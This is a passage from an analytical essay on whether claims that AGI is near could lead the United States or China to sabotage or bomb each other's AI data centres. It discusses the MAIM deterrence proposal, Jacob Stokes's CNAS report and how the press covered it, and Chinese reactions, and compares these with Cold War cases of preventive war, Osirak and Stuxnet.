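| The rival expects disaster if it does nothing | superintelligence is decisive, or its builders will lose control of it |
| The rival thinks it cannot wait or catch up | superintelligence is near, and progress will then be very fast |
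| The rival attacks the project | sabotage works and costs less than the disaster |
| The first state foresees this and holds back | the threat is credible |

Claims about AGI matter most to the second and third steps. A government that expected superintelligence in thirty years could compete or negotiate, and one that did not think superintelligence would be decisive could accept being second.

Fear of losing control also appears in the second step, but it leads to a different response than in Congress, where lawmakers who feared the technology itself mostly wanted to regulate American companies. Under MAIM, the same fear is a reason to sabotage a foreign project, because an uncontrolled AI would endanger every country. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in *Time* in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike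 to enforce a worldwide halt. He did not single out China. A government could therefore come to favour force without believing the race narrative.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an early summary, predicted that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". Soon after publication, by April, this was softened to a prediction that states may threaten sabotage as a deterrent. The change is significant because deterrence succeeds only if no attack takes place.

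Deterrence was only one of three parts of their strategy. The other two were keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping America competitive. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz considered these two highly conventional and thought essentially everyone could support competitiveness.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, restated the case for MAIM as three claims leading to two conclusions, and examined the grounds for each claim. The first claim is that China will expect to be left almost powerless. This concerns what Chinese leaders believe, so American forecasts cannot establish it.

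The belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage makes Beijing more willing to sabotage an American project and Washington more willing to continue despite that danger. A president who thinks superintelligence will settle the rivalry permanently may decide to accept the loss of a few data centres.

Sabotage may also achieve only a delay, and a series of small attacks to prolong that delay can be much more dangerous than any one of them. Suppose that each successful cyberattack sets a project back by two months. A two-year delay would then take 12 attacks. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a serious military confrontation, the chance of at least one confrontation would be 72 per cent.

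Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of MAIM later in 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that governments can learn a lot about foreign AI projects through hacking and espionage, and that they should watch for AI taking over AI research. They also pointed out that deterrence does not require certainty. This is a good reply, since a government may hold back even if sabotage would only probably succeed.

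The proposed line is harder to identify than it sounds. By January 2026, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Some observers would say AI had nearly taken over the research by then, while others would point out that people still chose the experiments. Two governments that had never agreed on a definition could easily disagree about whether either had crossed the line.

Events since March 2025 also count against the claim that MAIM described a situation that already existed. American companies have openly pursued superintelligence, their leaders have said it is close, and Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins the race for it wins. There is no public sign that China has tried to sabotage any of these projects. It may have done so secretly, or its leaders may not believe the companies or regard private laboratories as a state's bid for dominance. Whichever is true, MAIM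 looks more like a forecast of what governments might do later than an account of what they were doing in 2025.

### What Jacob Stokes wrote

On 27 August 2026 the think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security programme, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes considered a hypothetical in which AGI was imminent or already existed, and used what he called "informed speculation" to work out how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He expressly declined to judge whether or when AGI would arrive.

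He was sceptical of much of the strong AGI claim. He wrote that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength and influence, and do so more cheaply than by other means, which sometimes "could prove unworkable". He thought AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the main goal of Chinese AI, as it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

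Stokes divided the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. He warned that the phases might blur together, since AGI might not arrive at a single observable moment. He ended with nine recommendations, including keeping American technology out of Chinese AI, opening diplomatic channels with China, tracking the inputs to AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The fifth is to hold an exercise exploring in what circumstances and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI.

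The body of the report discusses military strikes, although the summary does not mention them. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha relaying *South China Morning Post* reporting, lists the kinds of intervention Stokes considered: diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and "kinetic" measures, the military term for physical force. The kinetic measures included strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, among them preventive strikes before China had AGI.

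The former Obama administration official's proposal for strikes applied only if China had AGI, or was close to it, and the United States did not have it. He thought this could happen through a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, although he cited an estimate that America was months ahead. Officials would then have to choose targets and weapons and consider whether a strike would start a general war. The French technology site Developpez reported in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* that he considered strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

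Those conditions looked unlikely in 2026. Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told the House's China committee in April that export controls and limited capital had left Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan testified that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if the competition depended entirely on computing power and the race to AGI.

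Stokes was less worried about cyberattacks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him suggesting that if a "laggard state" tried to sabotage the leading state's AGI by infiltration or hacking, this "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Bargaining theory also holds that an attack is easier to justify if it takes few resources and can be denied than if it is open. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States. But China was behind when Stokes wrote, so by his reasoning, Beijing also has a motive to hack American laboratories.

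At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to the work of an earlier generation of policymakers, who learned how nuclear weapons worked and used that knowledge to develop policy.

That assessment would be difficult, because a useful warning has to come before AGI does. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that China is about to reach AGI. Analysts have a test that detects this 90 per cent of the time, but also gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when China is not close. If the test raises an alarm, the chance that China is about to reach AGI is still only 32 per cent. A president who attacked on that evidence would probably be starting a war over a programme that was not close to AGI.

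Stokes's report included strikes on its list, although he did not commit himself to the view that AGI was near or that it would be decisive. An analyst can do this because preparing for a remote possibility requires few resources. The report therefore complicates the theory that holding those two beliefs leads to support for force. Forecasts of AGI still played a part, since Stokes cited them at the start as the reason the subject deserved attention, but he did not have to be convinced by them to write about strikes.

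### What the headlines did to it

On 2 September CNAS (2026) featured the report in a collection on Chinese AI and presented it as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries. Within days the report was known mainly for one option, bombing Chinese data centers. On 11 September the technology site TechRadar published *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026), which attributed the proposal to a "Former Obama Admin Official".

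The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also recorded the story in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the AI-written summary in its entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), critics widely condemned the recommendation as reckless. The OECD adds that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. The Taiwanese site i-Media gave a more careful account in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). Its headline describes bombing as one of the options, and the article explains that Stokes did not assume China would reach AGI first.

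| Source | How it presents the idea | How well this fits the report |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, summary | an exercise on when and how to intervene | accurate, but leaves out strikes |
| i-Media | bombing is among the options | well |
| Wilkins | it is time to consider strikes | fairly well, but the article wrongly says that Stokes assumed AGI was inevitable |
| OECD | a think tank proposes strikes | too strong |
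| Collins | bomb Chinese data centres | badly |

The summary can also mislead. It doesn't mention bombing, so someone who reads only that page might conclude that journalists invented it.

The exaggeration matters for threat perception because far more people see a headline than read a think-tank report. Stokes had asked officials to consider whether a strike could ever be justified, but a Chinese reader who saw only the TechRadar headline would think that a prominent American wanted to bomb China now.

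### Criticism and approval in the United States

News reports quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, more prominently than any other American critic. He warned that attacking Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it the height of recklessness to do so over how China "might or might not" use the centres in future.

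Hartung's second point is harder for supporters of strikes to answer. A data centre that trains an advanced model can also run hospital software or an online shop, and its purpose can change within days. An attacker would therefore have to infer what China meant to do with the computers, and would destroy civilian property if the inference was wrong.

Iran was already at war with the United States when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The attacks showed that data centres are vulnerable, but nobody has suggested that Iran wanted to stop Amazon from building AGI.

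Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, has warned that talk of strikes is spreading in American war colleges, where officers study strategy. He is well placed to hear such talk, but his warning is one person's impression, and officers at these colleges write about many wars that nobody intends to fight.

Published military writing gives some reason to take him seriously. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Ben Zweibelson from Marine Corps University Press, argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. Nuclear deterrence is one of those frameworks, and it is the main reason to think a country could tolerate a rival's AGI. An officer could accept Zweibelson's argument without favouring a strike, but would find it harder to argue that waiting was safe.

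### Option lists, contingency plans and policy

Whether Stokes's report and Beall's warning are evidence that the United States is preparing to attack depends on how far the idea of a preventive strike has spread from analysts to people who can order one.

| | Who produces it | What it contains | Known example concerning AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option list | analysts, often outside government | possible actions and their risks | Stokes's report |
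| Contingency plan | military planners and intelligence agencies | targets, forces, timing and legal advice | none |
| Policy | a president or cabinet | an order, a public threat or a stated doctrine | none |

Even an official plan to strike Chinese data centres would be weaker evidence of leaders' intentions than it seems. In 1930 the American military approved War Plan Red, for a war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada, although no president wanted such a war. Planners prepare for unlikely wars because they would have no time to plan after a war began. A plan to strike data centres would show that someone thought the possibility worth preparing for, but evidence of leaders' own discussions would be needed to tell whether they were inclined to use it.

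Stokes was asking agencies to start turning a list of options into a contingency plan. Working out what intelligence would justify a strike is an early stage of planning one, though officials might conclude that no obtainable intelligence would be good enough.

No public American document adopts the idea. It does not appear in the national strategies, in Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which predates Stokes's remarks by three months, or in the White House measures that followed in the autumn.

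Neither government appears to have answered Stokes directly. In September they were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, according to a Reuters report cited by i-Media, and Xi went ahead with his visit to Washington. If either government had taken Stokes's report as a sign of American policy, it would probably have said so or put off the talks. But a real plan would be secret, and both Trump's memorandum and its predecessor have classified annexes, so the public silence is better evidence about policy than about planning.

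### How China reacted

Chinese commentators took the report seriously but disagreed about what it meant. Guancha borrowed Hartung's words to call the idea of preventive strikes reckless. It noted that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but said that openly discussing such strikes makes the atmosphere more hostile.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, was much more aggressive. According to i-Media, he wrote on 5 September that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and against targets in the United States. He also called for a larger Chinese nuclear arsenal. Hu said he did not want a war, and that America would be deterred only if it believed an attack would bring it extremely heavy losses.

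Hu thought the proposal was hard to dismiss as one man's fantasy because Stokes had served on a national security staff. That inference is reasonable in a country where people close to the state rarely publish such ideas without permission, but it is less reliable in Washington, where former officials often publish ideas that their old colleagues dislike. Hu no longer edits the newspaper, so American readers could also read too much into his former job.

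A third reaction was to treat the proposal as a sign of weakness. On the same day, the Shanghai outlet 看看新闻 presented the views of Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in the city, in a video titled *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026). The headline attributes the talk of an attack to American anxiety. On that reading, Americans discuss strikes because they fear that China is catching up.

The closest thing to an official reply to Stokes's report came on 14 September, when a journalist asked the foreign ministry about American AI companies that called Chinese AI a threat. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益 应推动开放包容发展* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that all countries should work together on open and beneficial AI. Its headline gives the ministry's position that spreading talk of an AI threat serves nobody's interests. Guo was objecting to the companies' claims rather than to a plan for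 war, which suggests that the ministry either did not regard Stokes's report as American policy or preferred not to give it attention before Xi's trip.

### Fear of AGI and fear of the United States

If American talk of imminent AGI makes Beijing fear falling behind, it could give China the motive for sabotage that MAIM assumes. The published reactions offer little evidence of this. Guancha described AGI as a technological idea that nobody had yet realised, and objected to using it as a reason to attack civilian buildings. Hu's reported argument was about retaliation. Neither is reported to have said that China must build AGI before the Americans do.

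Differences in how the two countries think about AI help to explain this. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that Americans widely see the AI race as a sprint to AGI, while high-level discussion of the technology's potential in China is quite different. In April, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had recommended an AGI Manhattan Project, that it would be "a mistake" to assume China shared America's fixation on having the most advanced models. Chinese companies had taken the lead in open models, which compete on price and can run on a customer's own computers. A government pleased with that result has less reason to panic when an American executive says AGI is near.

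Chinese officials who doubt AGI are no less suspicious of American motives. An official in Beijing who believed that AGI would soon make America dominant would at least understand why an American might fear China getting it. An official who thinks AGI is hype is likely to see talk of it as an excuse, and to conclude that the real aim is to hold back China's economy. *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a change in American policy thinking that would support this conclusion. In 2021 and 2022, as Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review, the concern was mainly to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. It later became a concern that China in particular might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Someone who already resents the chip controls could easily see talk of air strikes as the next stage.

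Chinese leaders may privately be more worried about AGI than coverage in Chinese newspapers suggests. Stokes found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, and the AI results of 2026 gave Chinese leaders reason to pay attention. It would be hard to tell whether American forecasts had caused such a change, because Chinese officials can see for themselves what the models do.

Talk of strikes could also change how China builds its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal depends on each side being able to watch the other's AI projects and threaten its data centres. A Chinese planner who takes the threat seriously has good reason to scatter the computers, put some of them underground and conceal their purpose. American analysts would then know less about how close China was to AGI when they advised the president.

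## Past cases in which a rival's coming weapon was said to require action

Three times in the first twenty years of the nuclear age, officials warned American presidents that a communist rival would soon have a dangerous new weapon and advised them to act. The government has since declassified much of the record, so historians can compare what officials feared with what the rival was doing, which nobody can yet do with AGI.

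### The Soviet atomic bomb

In January 1947 Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans, warned the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic surprise defeat. The United States was still the only country with the bomb, and some officers concluded that it should use this advantage before losing it. Marc Trachtenberg's standard study of the debate, *A "Wasting Asset"*, takes its title from the belief that this advantage would not last.

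*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the argument for preventive war through the armed services. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, was the main author of a report which held that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. Destroying that force would then be self-defence. Under this definition, almost no war would count as preventive, because the rival's buildup would already have started it. An official could apply the same reasoning to a Chinese data centre.

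In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific also recommended being ready to strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the board's report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets so that he would consider them carefully. A covering letter explained that the paragraphs involved redefining aggression in law and making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

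The Air Force stood to gain from the argument for preventive war, because the services were fighting over a shrinking budget and airmen claimed that bombers could win a war quickly. But some advocates came from the Navy, whose civilian head, Francis Matthews, said in August 1950 that the country should accept "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study led by Karl Mueller, who later wrote about attacks on AGI projects, counts only a handful of officers, officials, academics and journalists who called for preventive war.

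Anderson lost his post that year after recommending preventive war in an interview. Time's *Background For War* quotes him saying "Give me the order to do it", and reports that Truman had muffled official discussion of preventive war while ordinary Americans kept talking about it. Truman later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks that Truman's memoirs attribute later ideas about deterrence to years when planners thought mainly about winning, so Truman may have had reasons besides principle for refusing preventive war.

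A strike also faced practical obstacles. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will, and might strengthen it. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. In the bargaining theory inequality, a strike therefore had a low chance of success and a very high cost.

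The official forecast was also wrong, but it put the Soviet bomb too late. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August, so the period in which America could have attacked without fear of atomic retaliation ended about four years earlier than the CIA had expected.

The United States responded by building up its military. In April 1950 a team led by Paul Nitze of the State Department finished *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper that treated 1954 as the year when the Soviet Union might be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. It said that America's atomic force could deliver "a powerful blow" but could not by itself improve the country's position in the Cold War. It rejected preventive war and called for a large military build-up. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the paper's purpose was to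 "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. Truman hesitated over the expense until North Korea invaded South Korea in June, after which the defence budget roughly tripled. As with the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, an actual event persuaded people who had heard the warnings but not acted on them.

President Dwight Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously in private than in public. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment, if the alternative was an endless and ruinous arms race. He later asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok ruined and ungoverned, and by the end of 1954 he had decided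 against preventive war.

Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in these years than many scholars had realised. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses a later book of his that includes this argument. Betts praises him for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind, but finds him a little too sympathetic to the logic of striking first. Even on Trachtenberg's reading, both presidents were drawn to the case for preventive war or heard it from people close to them, and neither acted on it.

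### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies began to predict a large Soviet force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which draws on an internal review of 1968, records how the estimates changed:

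| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | probably 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in service |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and that the United States never had fewer than the Soviets during the supposed gap.

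The analysts could not observe most of the Soviet Union, so they did not treat their failure to find missile bases as evidence that there were none. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large force quickly because missiles would be so useful to them. The CIA later concluded that Moscow had in fact decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. An analyst who concludes that Beijing has decided to race to AGI because China could build an enormous training centre makes the same mistake.

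Much of the public debate compared the missiles the Soviets could build with those the Americans planned to build. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, did not tell Congress until January 1960 that the government had begun to estimate what the Soviets would probably do. Forecasts of AGI are open to a similar confusion, because a listener can easily remember "could arrive by 2027" as "will arrive in 2027".

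The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the exaggeration. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Most of the boasting about AGI comes from American companies, and Chinese officials have to decide how much of it to believe.

Air Force intelligence consistently gave the highest estimates, and the Air Force stood to gain money and importance from them. The Army, which was competing for the same budget, often dissented with lower estimates. The high estimates also helped the Democrats, whose presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy, said on television in October 1960 that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association says it is hard to be sure of anyone's motives, and Kennedy was partly repeating estimates that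 the intelligence agencies later revised.

Spy satellite photographs showed that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a mission in late 1961. By then Kennedy was president and had sped up the American missile programme, and the build-up continued after the photographs had removed the reason for it. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos.

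Fear of the missile gap did not lead to a strike. Bargaining theory suggests this was because the United States expected its weakness to be temporary. American analysts thought their bombers and missiles would be vulnerable around 1961, but only until protected bases were ready. A country that expects to recover within a few years can spend money on protecting its forces instead of attacking. The strong AGI claim differs mainly in that the loser never catches up.

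American officials considered a first strike more seriously after they learned that the Soviet force was small. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen helped work out how a surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet Union's few missiles and bombers if war seemed unavoidable. Kennedy never ordered the attack. But the episode shows that correcting an inflated threat can make force more tempting, because a strike may turn out to be easier than people thought.

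### China's bomb

American forecasts of China's first nuclear test were much more accurate:

| Date of forecast | Source | First test expected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | intelligence agencies | most probably 1963 |
| February 1961 | Air Force | perhaps late 1961 |
| April 1962 | intelligence agencies | early 1963 if all went well, but probably later, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | intelligence agencies | early 1964 at best, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
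| 26 August 1964 | intelligence agencies | after the end of 1964 |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. The Air Force had again forecast the most alarming date. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) notes that Air Force planners wanted to respond by giving nuclear weapons to American allies, and possibly to India. Pressure also came from the Nationalist government in Taiwan, which hoped to reconquer the mainland and could not expect to do so once China had the bomb.

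Officials disagreed more about what a Chinese bomb would do than about when China would have one. According to one adviser, Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the question at length with colleagues from several agencies. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not reach the United States. He expected China's leaders to remain cautious and to use the bomb mainly for deterrence and prestige.

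*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs what the government considered. In early 1963 Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Their options included sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and a small nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a hawkish officer who signed the reply, called overt force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union cooperated.

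In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly to a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba he had approved in 1961.

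In April 1964 Robert Johnson completed a study of the strike options. He found that American bombers would need a great many flights to destroy the sites. A team of 100 Nationalist saboteurs could seriously damage them but not destroy them completely. Any attack might miss undiscovered targets, and would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson concluded that the threat did not justify such risks, although he thought covert action was the most politically feasible option if the United States could hide its role.

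He was right to worry about the targets. American analysts believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The bomb instead used uranium enriched at a plant in Lanzhou, which the analysts had thought was far from ready. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the most important plant.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their advice the same day. Ten days later his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. Robert Johnson's work probably contributed to the president's decision. One White House official wrote that if China was going to be cautious, there was "less incentive for us" to attack. But Bundy had remained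 attracted to using force even after Robert Johnson's studies. The president was also weeks from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

China promised on the day of the test never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not become the aggressor Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. George Rathjens, an arms-control official at the time, disputed the optimistic analysis, arguing that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

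In 1988 the historian Gordon Chang published the first documentary evidence that the White House had considered attacking China's nuclear sites. That year Bundy described the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Documents released later showed that the Pentagon had drawn up a plan for air attacks and that the CIA had studied sabotage. If American officials were making similar plans against Chinese AI today and kept them secret for as long, the public would learn of them around 2050.

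### Osirak and the limits of three cases

All three cases concern American decisions about nuclear weapons, and none ended in a strike. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, writes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which frustrates officials who want lessons from the past. The lesson depends heavily on which cases are chosen, since a researcher who instead picked Iraq in 1981, Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025 would conclude that fear of a rival's bomb regularly leads to war.

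On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. It was a single site above ground. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its army was fighting Iran. Israel's leaders also had a deadline, the reactor's startup, because destroying a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. That deadline did not depend on a forecast of when Iraq would have a bomb.

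The raid delayed the Iraqi programme but did not end it. Iraq rebuilt the programme and hid it, an effort that *Striking First* calls very successful. It judges that force can remove a nuclear programme permanently only if the attacker also replaces the government that wanted it. The United States replaced Iraq's government in 2003 and then found no substantial nuclear weapons programme.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump, who had already made winning the AI race his policy, ordered the American strikes. He thereby showed that he will use force against a weapons programme before it produces a weapon, at least when the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

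Like these targets, China had no nuclear weapons in early 1964, but it had an enormous army that had fought the United States in Korea, it could attack Taiwan, and Washington could not be sure that Moscow would stay out of a war. Today it also has hundreds of nuclear warheads. A president would not bomb China's nuclear sites when it had no warheads, so an open attack on its data centres now seems even less likely, unless leaders think AGI is far more dangerous than the bomb.

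### Why AGI is a different kind of target

Officials in 1947 knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but they argued about what a country with such bombs would do. Officials considering AGI must also argue about what it is and whether it would give its owner decisive power. This added uncertainty gives sceptics more reasons to hold back, but it also lets frightened officials imagine almost any loss.

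A nuclear test shows that a country has the bomb. In October 1964 American instruments detected China's first test, and within days aircraft had collected debris showing that the bomb used uranium. Satellite photographs similarly showed that the missile gap had been exaggerated. No photograph or air sample can show that a laboratory has reached AGI, so an exaggerated forecast could survive much longer than the claim of a missile gap did. Outsiders can learn what a model can do from benchmarks if they can test it, or from computer break-ins if they can see the damage.

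Large data centres are at least as visible from above as Baotou was, but two that look identical may be doing different work. They are also less valuable as targets once training is over, because a trained model is a set of files, and copies can survive in other buildings or other countries. Bombing an enrichment plant, by contrast, destroys machines that a rival needs for every new bomb.

A strike could still delay a rival's next model. Aschenbrenner assumed that larger computing clusters and better algorithms together bring a tenfold gain every year. At that pace, destroying nine-tenths of a rival's computers would undo about one year of progress, whereas Robert Johnson thought an attack on China's nuclear sites would delay its program by four or five years. The delay would be longer if export controls kept the rival from replacing its chips. Someone who expects AGI very soon might think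 even one year worthwhile.

Governments ran the nuclear programmes, so an analyst who learned what Khrushchev or Mao had decided knew most of what mattered. Most advanced AI is built by private companies, in both China and the United States. These companies publish results and compete for customers, and their employees sometimes resign and speak out, so outsiders know more about their projects than the CIA knew about China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. But analysts can easily mistake a company's ambition for a state's, and the companies now gain from the most alarming estimates, as an air force seeking bombers once did.

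Sabotage has also changed. In 1964 it would have meant dropping 100 men deep inside China and hoping that nobody traced them to Washington. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran. Journalists attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, and it did not start a war. Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson refused to begin an open conflict, but their refusals are much weaker evidence of what a president would do with a weapon like Stuxnet.
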